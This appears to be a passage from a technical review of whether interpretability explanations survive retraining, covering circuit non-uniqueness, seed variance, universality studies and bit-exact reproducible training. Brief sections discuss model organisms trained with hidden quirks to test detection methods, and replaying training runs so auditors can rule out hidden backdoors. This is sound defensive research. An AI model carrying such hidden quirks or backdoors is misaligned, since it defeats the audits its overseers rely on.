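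Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. Each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logical operations in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed the units' activations and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

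As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced that number, at least up to four operations. Choosing the circuit with the fewest components didn't single out one explanation.

These totals overstate the disagreement for some purposes, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different set of units as a separate, incompatible explanation. A language model also has to handle far more than four inputs, which could rule out many of the alternative explanations. The researchers accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but say that anyone who believes the problem disappears there has to show why.

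Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict what a network will do can use any circuit that predicts it correctly, but one who wants to edit the network needs more than correct predictions. If two circuits imply different results when a unit is switched off, the engineer can switch it off in the full network and see which was right. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should also have to justify what an explanation leaves out, which would rule out a circuit that works alone but omits units the full network depends on.

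Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so researchers usually estimate the importance of each connection and keep the highest-scoring ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces the instability of the resulting circuits to three sources. A connection's importance varies from input to input even when researchers calculate it exactly, they average it over a limited number of inputs, and they then apply a cut-off, so a small difference in score can decide whether a connection is included. More inputs would make the averages more precise, but connections close to the cut-off could still be included in one analysis and left out of another. The paper notes that a stable core of connections may exist despite this variation, since its measures treat all connections as equally important.

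*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) shows that some of the instability comes from the method. It repeats the search for a circuit on new samples of data, then scores the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections with 80 in common would score 80/120, or 0.67. On GPT-2 and Pythia language models, a new method, CEAP, generally scored at least as high as an established one, EAP-IG. The paper also searches separately for each prompt template, because different wordings of a task activated different circuits. Mixing the templates could make this real difference in the model's behaviour look like noise in the method.

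### Varying one seed at a time

An analyst can separate the two sources of randomness by changing one seed at a time. She first keeps the model fixed and runs the explanation method with several seeds. Then she keeps the method's seed fixed and explains several models that differ only in their training seeds.

Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, separately varied the network's seed and the explanation method's seed, using networks that predict from students' weekly activity whether they will pass a course. For each of four online courses, Swamy trained five networks with different seeds and explained their predictions for the same 100 students. The explanation method searched for the smallest change in a student's behaviour that would change the prediction. Swamy then took the most accurate of the five networks and repeated the explanations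 with five seeds for the method.

Changing the network's seed caused large differences in the importance scores, while changing the method's seed caused much smaller ones, and almost none in two of the courses. In a course on signal processing, the time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.34 in one network and 0 in another, although the five networks were about equally accurate. Rerunning the method on one network would have missed nearly all of this variation.

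Unlike in the earlier test, both seeds caused a lot of variation when Swamy extended the test to LIME and SHAP and to two smaller courses. Swamy attributes LIME's high variation to its limit of ten features. Repeating the test with more samples would show how much of that variation was ordinary sampling error.

When the explanation method is noisy, the comparison between networks includes its noise too. Using the same seed for every network doesn't cancel the error, because the same altered inputs produce different outputs in each one. If the two sources are independent, their variances add up:

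s²_observed = s²_model + s²_method.

Suppose a feature's importance has a standard deviation of 0.05 across networks when each network is explained once, and 0.03 across the method's seeds on a single network. The standard deviation due to the networks is then √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04. Averaging nine explanations per network would reduce the method's contribution to 0.01 and the observed standard deviation to about 0.041. This correction would hardly affect Swamy's first result, where the method's variation was small, but it could matter for LIME and SHAP. The method's noise may also differ between networks, and Swamy measured it on only one network per course.

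For a bank explaining why its network flagged a transfer, only the variation across the method's seeds is an error in the explanation.

An explanation can pass the first half of the test without being unique. A program that always returned the same one of the 85 XOR circuits would show no variation across seeds. An analyst has to search for the others deliberately, for instance by forbidding one of the connections in the first circuit and running the search again.

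## Testing whether an explanation survives retraining

Suppose the bank's analysts find that their network flags transfers mainly when the payee is new, and they want to publish this as a finding about fraud. The explanation may be correct for their network and still be weak evidence about fraud, because another training run on the same records might have produced an equally accurate network that relies on the time of day. To find out, they have to retrain the network and explain the new version.

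### Claims that need the test

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes "idiographic" claims, which describe one case, from "nomothetic" claims, which describe a population. An explanation of why the deployed network flagged last night's transfer is idiographic, so no other network can confirm or refute it. The claim that language models of a certain size develop a particular circuit is nomothetic, and a study of one model has a sample size of one. Trott argues that most research on the internals of language models aims at general claims, although the field has no clear principles for choosing a representative sample of models.

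The population a claim covers also determines what to vary. Researchers can test a claim about what an architecture learns from a dataset by keeping the data and changing the seeds. They also need other datasets to test a claim about the architecture in general or about the world, because every run on the same data can pick up the same flaw. Nearly all the sampled horse classifiers described earlier relied on a watermark in the corner of the picture. That explanation would probably survive any number of training runs on those photographs, even though the watermark has nothing to do with horses.

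Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, give the example of a circuit found in a model trained on data about a disease. Researchers should not treat the circuit as an account of the disease unless it reappears when they retrain the model from different initial weights. This test is a sensible minimum, but it would not catch a flaw in the data.

Much of the interest in retraining comes from the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. In a 2020 passage that Trott quotes, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for them in every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and study each from scratch.

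### Running the test

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the network several times, changing only the seeds, and record which random choices the seeds control.
2. Confirm that the networks perform equally well, and set aside any run that failed.
3. Align the networks, so that the comparison is between parts that do the same job.
4. Explain every network with the same method, settings and inputs, and compare the results with the agreement expected by chance.
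5. Report how often the finding recurs and how much it varies, instead of showing one typical explanation.

Without the second step, a run that learned the task badly could make a good explanation look unstable. Equally accurate networks can still decide some cases differently, so researchers usually compare explanations of a single decision only on inputs where all the networks agree.

The number of runs limits what the fifth step can establish. A finding that recurs in all five of five runs could still be missing from as many as 45 percent of the networks the procedure would produce. Even at that rate, all five runs would show the finding about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). If the finding recurs in all 50 of 50 runs, the limit falls to about 6 percent.

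### Matching the parts of two networks

A very small network shows why the third step matters. It computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is 0 for negative inputs, x for inputs between 0 and 1, and 1 for anything larger. One hidden unit computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(x − 1), and the output layer subtracts the second from the first.

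Suppose a second training run produces the same two units in the opposite positions, with the output weights swapped to match. The two networks give the same output for every x, but "unit 1 becomes active as soon as the input is positive" is true of one and false of the other. An analyst who compares them position by position would conclude that the explanation had not survived. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways.

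The remedy is to match units by their outputs on the same inputs. On the inputs −1, 0, 1 and 2, the unit that computes ReLU(x) gives 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the other gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each unit has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart in the other network and 0.87 with the other unit there. Correlation also ignores differences of scale. This is useful because a unit that computes ReLU(2x) with an output weight of ½ contributes the same amount to the network's output as one that computes ReLU(x) with an output weight of 1.

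Transformers, the networks behind most language models, allow another kind of rearrangement. Their layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Suppose this list has two numbers, the model represents a word as (3, 1), and a later layer reads it with the weights (2, 1), getting 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Rotating both the word and the weights by 90 degrees gives (−1, 3) and (−1, 2), and the result is still (−1) × (−1) + 2 × 3 = 7. Reading the rotated word with the old weights gives 2 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 1. Reordering units can't undo a general rotation, because each number in the rotated list may be a mixture of all the numbers in the original.

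To align two residual streams, researchers run both models on the same text and look for the rotation that brings one set of activations closest to the other:

R = arg min_O ‖A_N O − A_0‖.

A_N and A_0 are tables of activations with one row per token, O ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the double bars denote the overall size of the remaining differences. This is the Procrustes method. The alignment must also hold on new text, because a flexible alignment can produce agreement by itself. Any two vectors of equal geometric length can be rotated onto each other, so a perfect match on one token is not evidence of real agreement.

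Explanations that refer only to the input need no alignment. The word "refund" is the same word for every network.

### Word scores after retraining

Madhyastha and Jain (2019) ran an early test of this kind in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*. They trained two older types of text classifier, convolutional networks and LSTMs, with ten seeds each, on tasks such as recognising positive film reviews. They measured the importance of words by gradients, by LIME, and by attention, the weight a network gives each word when combining them. On average, 40 to 60 percent of the most important units differed between seeds. In one example, two networks classified a sentence correctly and confidently while attending to completely different words.

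To compare lists of important words, they used the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the listed words that do not appear in both lists. Two lists of five words with three in common contain seven different words, four of them unshared, so their distance is 57 percent. The distance can therefore seem high even when two lists share most of their words. Some of the variation in LIME's lists may also have come from LIME's own random sampling.

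Madhyastha and Jain assume that a model that performs well should base its decisions on roughly the same factors whatever the seed. But language is redundant, so two accurate networks could rely on different words. In a review that calls a film "dull and overlong", for example, either word is a good sign of a negative opinion. Madhyastha and Jain also proposed averaging the weights after every batch, which cut the standard deviation of accuracy by an average of 72 percent. For the convolutional networks on records of diabetes patients, the standard deviation fell from 2.26 percentage points to 0.25, though mean accuracy also fell, from 87.4 percent to 85.9.

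Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, ran a much larger and better controlled test. They fine-tuned a language model 200 times in each setting, kept a group of models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and used only texts that all of these models labelled the same way. They explained the labels with layer-wise relevance propagation, which makes no random draws, so all the variation in the explanations came from the models. For each text, they correlated every model's word scores with the average scores of the other models and averaged these correlations.

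One task was to classify ten-word sentences that contained either "John" or "James". All 100 selected models were perfectly accurate, and their explanations were almost identical, with nearly all the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words before training lowered the agreement slightly. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that models could recognise the former "James" class only by the absence of "John". Agreement for that class fell to about 0.7. The method can give relevance only to words that are present, so it could not highlight the absence of "John".

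A correlation of 0.7 with an average implies weaker agreement between individual models, because averaging removes noise. If each explanation is a shared pattern plus independent noise, the correlation between two models' explanations is roughly the square of their correlation with the average, or about 0.5 here.

On more realistic texts, stability differed between the two classes of press articles, information and opinion, and between that task and classifying astrophysics and mathematics abstracts. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but acknowledge that the texts also differed in length and language. In all these tests, the seed controlled only the order of the data, dropout and the initial weights of the final classifier. Every run started from the same pre-trained model, so the results probably understate how much explanations would vary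 between models trained from scratch.

### Heads and neurons in separately trained models

The attention heads of a transformer are components that bring information from earlier tokens into the calculation for the current one. For each token, a head produces a set of weights that add up to 1, showing how much it takes from each position. Bali and colleagues compared these weights across 26 architectures, training the models with 2, 4 or 8 layers 50 times each and those with 12 layers five times each. For head h in one run, they calculated

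S_h = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_n max_j s(h, j, n),

where N is the number of runs and s(h, j, n) is the average similarity, over 100 prompts, between h and head j in the same layer of run n. Taking the best match deals with the arbitrary order of heads. The similarity s is again a cosine.

In a model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, average head stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. Stability in the middle layers dropped further in models with more layers. Replacing the Adam training method with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at every step, made heads in these deeper models considerably more stable, and so more reproducible, with almost no effect on how well the models predicted text.

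Bali and colleagues also found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. They suggest that longer prompts allow more varied interactions, but the measure may be partly responsible. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head in every model has the same attention pattern there. For example, a head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token match only at the first token, so their similarity is 0.2 on a 5-token prompt and 0.02 on a 50-token prompt. The scores would be easier to interpret if they were compared with the best match expected between unrelated heads.

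The residual stream looked much more stable than the heads, but the researchers compared residual streams with a different measure, which ignores rotations, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared individual neurons across five separately trained GPT-2 Small models, using activations recorded on 5 million tokens. They found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model, then subtracted its highest correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other model's layer, which served as a chance baseline. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5, so a neuron with a best correlation of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.30 would qualify.

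By this standard, 5.7 percent of neurons were universal at the last of three checkpoints, three-quarters of the way through training. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 increased the share to 11.3 percent, and raising it to 0.6 reduced the share to 2.4 percent. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, especially in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues report that switching off all the other neurons, about 94 percent of the total, made little difference. That would be remarkable, but their description of the method mentions "control" neurons, so they may have removed a smaller set. The result needs replication before anyone concludes that the models' predictions depend mostly on the universal neurons.

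Trott studied which properties of one simple component, the one-back head, recur across seeds. A one-back head directs most of its attention to the preceding token. Trott measured this attention at 16 points during training in nine seeds of each of four Pythia language models, with 14 to 410 million weights. In all of them, strong one-back attention appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The growth curves of two seeds had an average correlation of 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when their sizes differed. Any two curves that start flat and then rise will correlate strongly, so the shared timing is more convincing evidence than these correlations.

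The heads' positions varied much more. In the smallest model, one-back heads usually formed in the third or fourth layer, depending on the seed. The claim that models of this kind develop a one-back head early in training therefore survived retraining, but the claim that the head is in the third layer did not. According to Trott, components of two models might also correspond by performing the same function, connecting to other components in the same way, or occupying similar regions of weight space. The experiment recorded where the heads attended but not how that affected the model's predictions, so it did not test their function.

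### The claim that seeds differ by a rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the boldest claim for universality. It claims that separately trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function and that their residual streams differ only by a random rotation. The evidence comes from nine seeds of Pythia-70M and two groups of five toy models, of about 104,000 weights each, that track nested brackets.

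In the main test, McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one Pythia model's activations and used it to reconstruct the other models' activations. McCann used a single autoencoder because two can differ even when they describe the same model. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. It ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer without alignment, and from 0.85 to 0.99 after aligning the activations with a Procrustes rotation.

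That is a large improvement, but explained variance is a weak test of whether two models share features. In the toy models, the sparse autoencoders also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A high score may therefore show only that the activations have a similar overall spread. The correlation between one feature's activity in two models is more informative. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, so the features do agree, but they are far from identical.

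McCann could not match the toy models' weights to one another. After the best alignment found, the largest remaining error was more than 260 times the threshold set in advance. The effects of removing components from one network only moderately predicted the effects in the others, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. These results fit the weaker claim that the models have similar geometry after rotation but do not use identical parts.

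McCann also reports that the fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from random ones. This suggests that the models' coordinate systems are unrelated, as expected from random initial weights. It does not show that the features are the same, because fitting a rotation between quite different models could also produce a random-looking rotation.

Another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each Pythia model and compared their features without applying any rotation. In the intermediate layers, at least 99 percent of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. If the feature directions were unrelated, the best match among 4,096 features in 512 dimensions would usually be below 0.2. The features may match because the sparse autoencoders started from the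 same random weights and kept much of their initial directions. Repeating the comparison with different starting seeds would test this.

### Methods that work on some training runs

Retraining can change whether an explanation method works at all. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) examined a common way to explain vision transformers. These models cut a picture into patches, represent each patch by a token, and usually classify the picture from an extra "class token". To explain a classification, researchers apply the final classifier to each patch token instead, expecting the patches that show an elephant to score highest for "elephant".

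Schaffer and colleagues measured how often the object's patches scored higher, on average, than the background's. They called a model aligned if this happened in at least two-thirds of pictures, inverted if it happened in less than one-third, and unexplainable in between. Of two standard classifiers, ViT-B/16 scored the object higher in 98.4 percent of pictures and DeiT-S/16 in only 1.4 percent, although both were accurate. Models trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, were consistently inverted.

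These models differ in many ways besides their seeds, so the researchers also trained small transformers on artificial pictures of an object surrounded by random noise. They used 147 combinations of settings with three seeds each. The contrast between the object's variation and the noise strongly influenced which kind of map a model produced, but models with the same settings and different seeds could still produce different kinds. With three seeds per combination, the experiment gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

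They also prove that one small transformer can make optimal classifications with all three kinds of map. In a simplified example, suppose the object's patches contain evidence of 4 for "elephant" and the background contains 0. The network multiplies the evidence by α when it copies it to the class token, and the classifier divides by α, so the answer is the same for any nonzero α. Applying the classifier directly to the patches skips the multiplication but still divides by α, so the object scores 4 if α is 1, −4 if α is −1, and 0.04 if α is 100, while the background always scores 0.

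In this example, the network always uses the object. Someone who read the inverted map literally would wrongly conclude that the network uses the background. The maps change with α because the method assumes that patch tokens and class tokens use the same code, and training on the final answer alone does not enforce this.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found much less variation between seeds in a different setting. They studied "model organisms", language models trained to have a known quirk so that researchers can test whether explanation methods discover it. The quirks were believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They made 61 models using seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

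For the cake quirk, they trained each version with three different orders of the data, and the explanation methods' success hardly changed. But success varied greatly between training methods. Activation oracles, one of the explanation methods, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They identified the quirk in 41.1 percent of tests on the original models and in only 16.3 percent on models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

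Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on data order is limited, because the explanation methods generally did poorly on the cake quirk and low scores leave little room for variation between models. The runs also started from the same model and differed only in the order of the data. The comparison between training methods provides stronger evidence. It suggests that researchers who test an explanation method on ten seeds from one training recipe may still learn little about how it performs on models trained another way.

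### Why the results disagree

The studies changed different parts of training and asked for different kinds of agreement.

| Study | Compared | What changed between runs | How the parts were matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhyastha and Jain | Important words | Training of the classifier | By word |
| Loncour and colleagues | Word scores | Fine-tuning only | By word |
| Bali and colleagues | Every attention head | All training | Best match in the same layer |
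| Nandan and colleagues | Every neuron | All training | Best match, minus a baseline |
| Trott | One kind of head | All training | By behaviour |
| McCann | Residual streams | All training | Rotation |
| Schaffer and colleagues | Kind of patch map | All training | By position in the picture |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Success in finding a quirk | Order of fine-tuning data | By quirk |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies describe models at different levels. Most neurons in GPT-2 had no close partner in another model, while every Pythia model developed at least one head with strong one-back attention. These findings are compatible because many arrangements of neurons can support the same behaviour. Trott's criterion is also easier to meet, since it requires only one suitable head per model, whereas the other two studies of heads and neurons looked for a partner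 for every component.

Without alignment, the same features in a different order look like different features, but a very flexible alignment with a lenient score can make different features look the same. The neuron study is strict because it allows no mixing of neurons and subtracts a baseline, while the rotation study is lenient when it relies on explained variance. Neither study gives a single correct percentage for how similar two models are.

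Whether explanations agree across retrained models also depends on the task. When one word determines the answer, accurate models largely have to rely on that word, and their explanations agree. Retraining can produce more varied solutions when any of several clues is sufficient, or when the clue is the absence of something.

The effect of model size is less clear. Trott found that larger models agreed more closely in timing, while Bali and colleagues, who measured a different property, found that stability dropped more in the middle layers of deeper models. The studies of heads and neurons used models with at most 410 million weights, so they provide little direct evidence about the much larger models that companies now deploy.

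### When an explanation does not recur

Some differences between networks remain after any reordering or rescaling of units. The small function from earlier can also be written as

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(−x).

For an input of 0.3, this gives 1 − 0.7 + 0 = 0.3, as before, and the two formulas agree for every other input. This network also has two hidden units, but they become active when the input falls below 1 and below 0, instead of when it rises above those values. A researcher who had studied only the original network might claim that networks compute this function with units that switch on as the input rises. The new network is a counterexample to that claim, but the explanation of the original network still describes every step of that network's calculation.

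Bali and colleagues warn that circuits nobody has tested on other training runs may be "stochastic artifacts rather than robust accounts of a model's intrinsic mechanisms". The warning is right about circuits that researchers present as typical of an architecture, but a circuit can arise by chance in one training run and still be the mechanism that the resulting model uses.

Disagreement between explanations could also mean that the method is wrong about some of the networks, as with the inverted patch maps. Researchers cannot distinguish this from a real difference in how the networks work by retraining alone, so they have to intervene in each network. If, according to the explanations, one network relies on "dull" and another on "overlong", they can remove each word in turn and see which network's score changes. Both explanations pass this test if each network responds to the word named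 in its own explanation.

Agreement between explanations needs the same check, because a repeatable method can still describe a network badly. In the sentences without "John", the words with the highest average relevance tended to be at the beginning, at the end, and around the replaced word. This may be part of the reason the explanations still had a correlation of 0.7 when there was no informative word.

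The bank's analysts could train 50 equally accurate networks and test each one by changing the payee and the time of day in the same set of transfers. Suppose 30 networks respond mainly to the payee and 20 mainly to the time. The analysts should not claim that any network trained on these records will rely mainly on whether the payee is new, though they can report that most of theirs did. If the deployed network is one of the 30, and its score for a customer's transfer drops when the analysts substitute a familiar payee, they can still tell that customer that the new payee raised the score.

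## Explaining why training produced this model and not another

Of the bank's 50 networks, 30 rely mainly on the payee and 20 on the time of day. The deployed network is one of the 30, but nobody can tell from its weights why training made it rely mainly on the payee rather than the time of day. To find out, the analysts have to go back to its training run.

### Replaying a training run

To replay a training run, an engineer starts from the same initial weights and repeats every step with the same batch, random draws and arithmetic. If the replay is exact, the final weights have the same hash as the original final weights. The engineer can also start from a checkpoint, a copy of the training state saved partway through, as long as it includes the optimiser's running averages, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data.

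The order of the training data is hard to reproduce when the number of processors changes, because ordinary software then distributes the examples differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn avoided this when it trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Gensyn turned the training text into one numbered sequence of 4,097-token windows and assigned a range of windows to each training step before dividing the work among processors. With R processors, processor r takes the windows whose numbers leave a remainder of r when divided by R. Changing the number of processors then changes which processor reads window 1,000, but not the step that uses it.

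An ordinary random number generator produces its numbers one after another, so on a GPU the number a calculation receives can depend on how the software divided the work. Gensyn's generator instead calculates the number at position i directly from the seed and i.

A library's deterministic mode usually guarantees repeatable results only on one type of machine. For example, some processors calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.11 × 1.11 − 1.23 gives 0.0021 if the processor rounds once. If it rounds twice, the product 1.2321 first becomes 1.23, and the answer is 0. Donaghy's team would get different weights from these two types of processor, so their software forces every machine to round twice.

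All this is meant to let outsiders check that a model really came from the published data and code, without a hidden backdoor. Gensyn released a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and an auditor can replay a single step on a home computer. Many auditors could together cover the whole run. However, *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the method as taking 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training.

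### Noise from the hardware

In 2022, most research on differences between training runs concerned seeds and other choices in the algorithm. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, measured how much variation the hardware and software added. They trained image classifiers while varying only the seeds, only the arithmetic, both, or, as a control, neither.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on the ImageNet picture collection, average accuracy was between 76.58 and 76.61 percent in the three varying conditions. Individual predictions changed much more. Two networks trained with the same seeds disagreed on 14.68 percent of the test pictures because of rounding alone, and networks trained with different seeds but controlled arithmetic disagreed on 14.89 percent.

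In another test, the researchers put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures into a single batch and changed only their order. The gradient is an average over the whole batch, so the order makes no mathematical difference, but it does change the rounding. The trained networks classified some pictures differently, even on Google's TPU, a processor designed to repeat its calculations exactly. Training without random batches therefore doesn't guarantee the same model unless the order of addition is also fixed.

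The effects were larger for small groups. On a collection of celebrity portraits, the standard deviation of accuracy for older people was up to 3.3 times the figure for the whole collection, and the standard deviation of the false-negative rate for men was up to 4.6 times the overall figure. Pictures of men with the attribute the network had to recognise made up only 0.8 percent of the training data.

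Zhuang and colleagues conclude that training noise can add to a model's bias against underrepresented groups. Error rates vary more for small groups partly because one changed answer moves a small group's error rate more than a large group's. The results show that overall accuracy can be stable while results for a minority are unstable. They are weaker evidence that training noise affects each member of that minority more than it affects members of larger groups.

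Removing the hardware noise increased GPU time by 1 to 111 percent for ten widely used networks. For a small test network with large filters, deterministic training took 7.46 times as long on the oldest GPU tested.

### Bit-exact training since 2022

Exact repetition has since become more common in large-scale training. *DASH* (2026) describes it as increasingly standard in industry, although it can still cut throughput by up to 37.9 percent. DASH reduces that loss by rescheduling part of the attention calculation. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), DeepSeek made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic.

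Many smaller projects still train models without exact reproducibility. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026), which trains language models with one-bit weights, reports that GPU rounding made the losses of runs with the same seed differ by up to about 0.02. In some unstable set-ups, rounding could determine whether training stalled.

Rhyner and colleagues get identical results from different manufacturers' GPUs by avoiding intermediate rounding instead of fixing the order in which it happens. They work with MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which each number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, positive or negative, multiplied by a scale that 32 numbers share. Measured in halves, these are whole numbers up to 12, so the product of two is a whole number up to 144. The 32-bit format that holds the sums can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly. If all the scales are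 equal, a GPU can therefore add 116,508 such products in any order without rounding.

When scales are unequal, the sums can need more bits than the number format can hold. For many of the calculations, the software checks in advance whether this could happen and recalculates the doubtful results with a slower exact method. Where the check would rarely rule this out, the software uses exact methods from the start. In a 200-step test on a model with 8 billion weights, AMD and NVIDIA GPUs produced training states that were identical in every bit, though 200 steps is a short run. With larger inputs, the method added 11.8 to 60.5 percent to the time per step.

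*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproducibility of large models "a *tractable engineering problem* rather than a fundamental limit". The newer training systems support this.

### How early changes alter the final network

Researchers who can replay a training run exactly can change one thing and see what happens. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained image classifier and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then finished training both copies with the same batches, the same image augmentations and deterministic arithmetic, so any difference between the finished models came from the change to the weights.

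Their main measure was the barrier between two trained networks. It is the greatest rise in loss on the straight line from one set of weights to the other, compared with the loss expected from the two ends:

B = max_α [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)].

Here ℓ is the loss, θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights, and α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and a loss of (w² − 1)². The loss is 0 at w = 1 and at w = −1, but 1 at the midpoint, w = 0, so the barrier is 1. Even with no randomness, a small difference in the starting weight can decide the result, since gradient descent with small steps goes to 1 if it starts at 0.001 and to −1 if it starts at −0.001.

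In their 20-layer network, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5 percent of training. Halfway through training, a change had to be very large, about 10 percent of the scale of the initial weights, to produce one.

Two networks separated by a barrier can still compute the same function. If the one-weight model computes w²x, for example, weights of 1 and −1 give the same output. Kwok and colleagues therefore looked for a reordering of the units that would remove the barrier, and found none. The networks' internal representations also differed. The researchers acknowledge that a better matching method might find an equivalence they missed, but the evidence suggests that the networks learned different things.

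A wider, shallower network and a slower start to training both reduced the sensitivity, but even together they did not eliminate it. Fine-tuning a pre-trained network was generally much more stable than training from scratch, although for some language tasks, more pre-training made fine-tuning less stable.

The bank could use the same procedure to find out when its network came to depend on the payee. The analysts would return to checkpoints from different stages, make small changes, and finish training from each. If early changes often led to networks that used the time of day instead, and later changes never did, the analysts would know roughly when the dependence on the payee became settled.

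### What a replay leaves unexplained

A replay without such changes explains much less. Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity to the starting value with the logistic map, a rule from population biology that turns a number x into 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, a start at 0.51 gives 0.530 and a start at 0.52 gives 0.996. Anyone can repeat either calculation exactly and inspect every step, but this gives little idea of what happens between the two starting points. A start at 0.515, for example, gives 0.115, well below both results.

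Training has many more steps and billions of weights, so the problem is worse. A full log would record which batch moved each weight and by how much, but not which movements mattered to the bank's network or what a different shuffle of the data would have done.

Even the effect of a single training example can depend on the order in which the model sees the data. The one-weight model from the section on fixing the weights trains on (1, 1) and (1, 3). When (1, 1) came first, the final weight was 1.75. Without (1, 3), it would have been 0.5, so that example added 1.25. In the opposite order, the final weight was 1.25, so (1, 3) added only 0.75. Its average contribution over the two possible orders was 1.

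Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, say that researchers often confuse these two kinds of attribution. The figure of 1.25 helps explain the model the run produced, while the average of 1 describes what the example usually does under this training procedure. An engineer who wants to know why the deployed model has the weight it does needs the 1.25, and one deciding whether to keep the example for future runs needs the average.

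### Learning opacity

Stein and Raidl call the difficulty of understanding how training unfolds "learning opacity", in contrast to prediction opacity, which concerns what a trained network has learned. Learning opacity can remain even when researchers have a complete description of the process, because they lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to recognise the typical consequences of a choice without running the calculation and to use that knowledge to get the behaviour they want.

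Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to three properties of training. Training is sensitive to how the initial weights are chosen. It contains feedback, because every weight affects the gradient, which then changes every weight. It is also sensitive to the training data and their order.

On the evidence cited, randomness accounts for very little of the difficulty in explaining why training produced one model and not another. The experiments on initial weights compare different rules for choosing the weights, rather than different draws under one rule. In one experiment, changing only the spread of the distribution altered the test error by up to 12 percent. In another, training succeeded under one rule and failed under the other. An engineer could fix every draw and still be unable to foresee results like these.

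Feedback doesn't require random numbers either, since the deterministic logistic map also has it. Stein and Raidl cite experiments on data order in which researchers deliberately showed a network easy examples before harder ones, which changed how well and how quickly it learned. They also cite a 2017 experiment by Koh and Liang in which an invisible change to one training picture reversed the predictions for 16 of 30 test pictures.

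Random draws matter because they supply many of the small differences that training amplifies. Fixing the seed removes those differences but does not make training less sensitive to small changes, as Kwok and colleagues showed by holding all the noise constant. Part of what people blame on randomness therefore comes from this sensitivity, which a deterministic procedure can have to the same degree.

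Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is irreducible, because removing its causes would fundamentally change how machine learning works. Their argument is strongest for the data, since a network insensitive to its training data would learn nothing. It gives weaker support for a general limit on prediction. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers can forecast a language model's final loss quite accurately from its size and the amount of computation, even though they cannot forecast its individual weights. Stein and Raidl also suggest looking for a coarser level of description, as physicists do when they describe a gas by its temperature instead of the path of every molecule.

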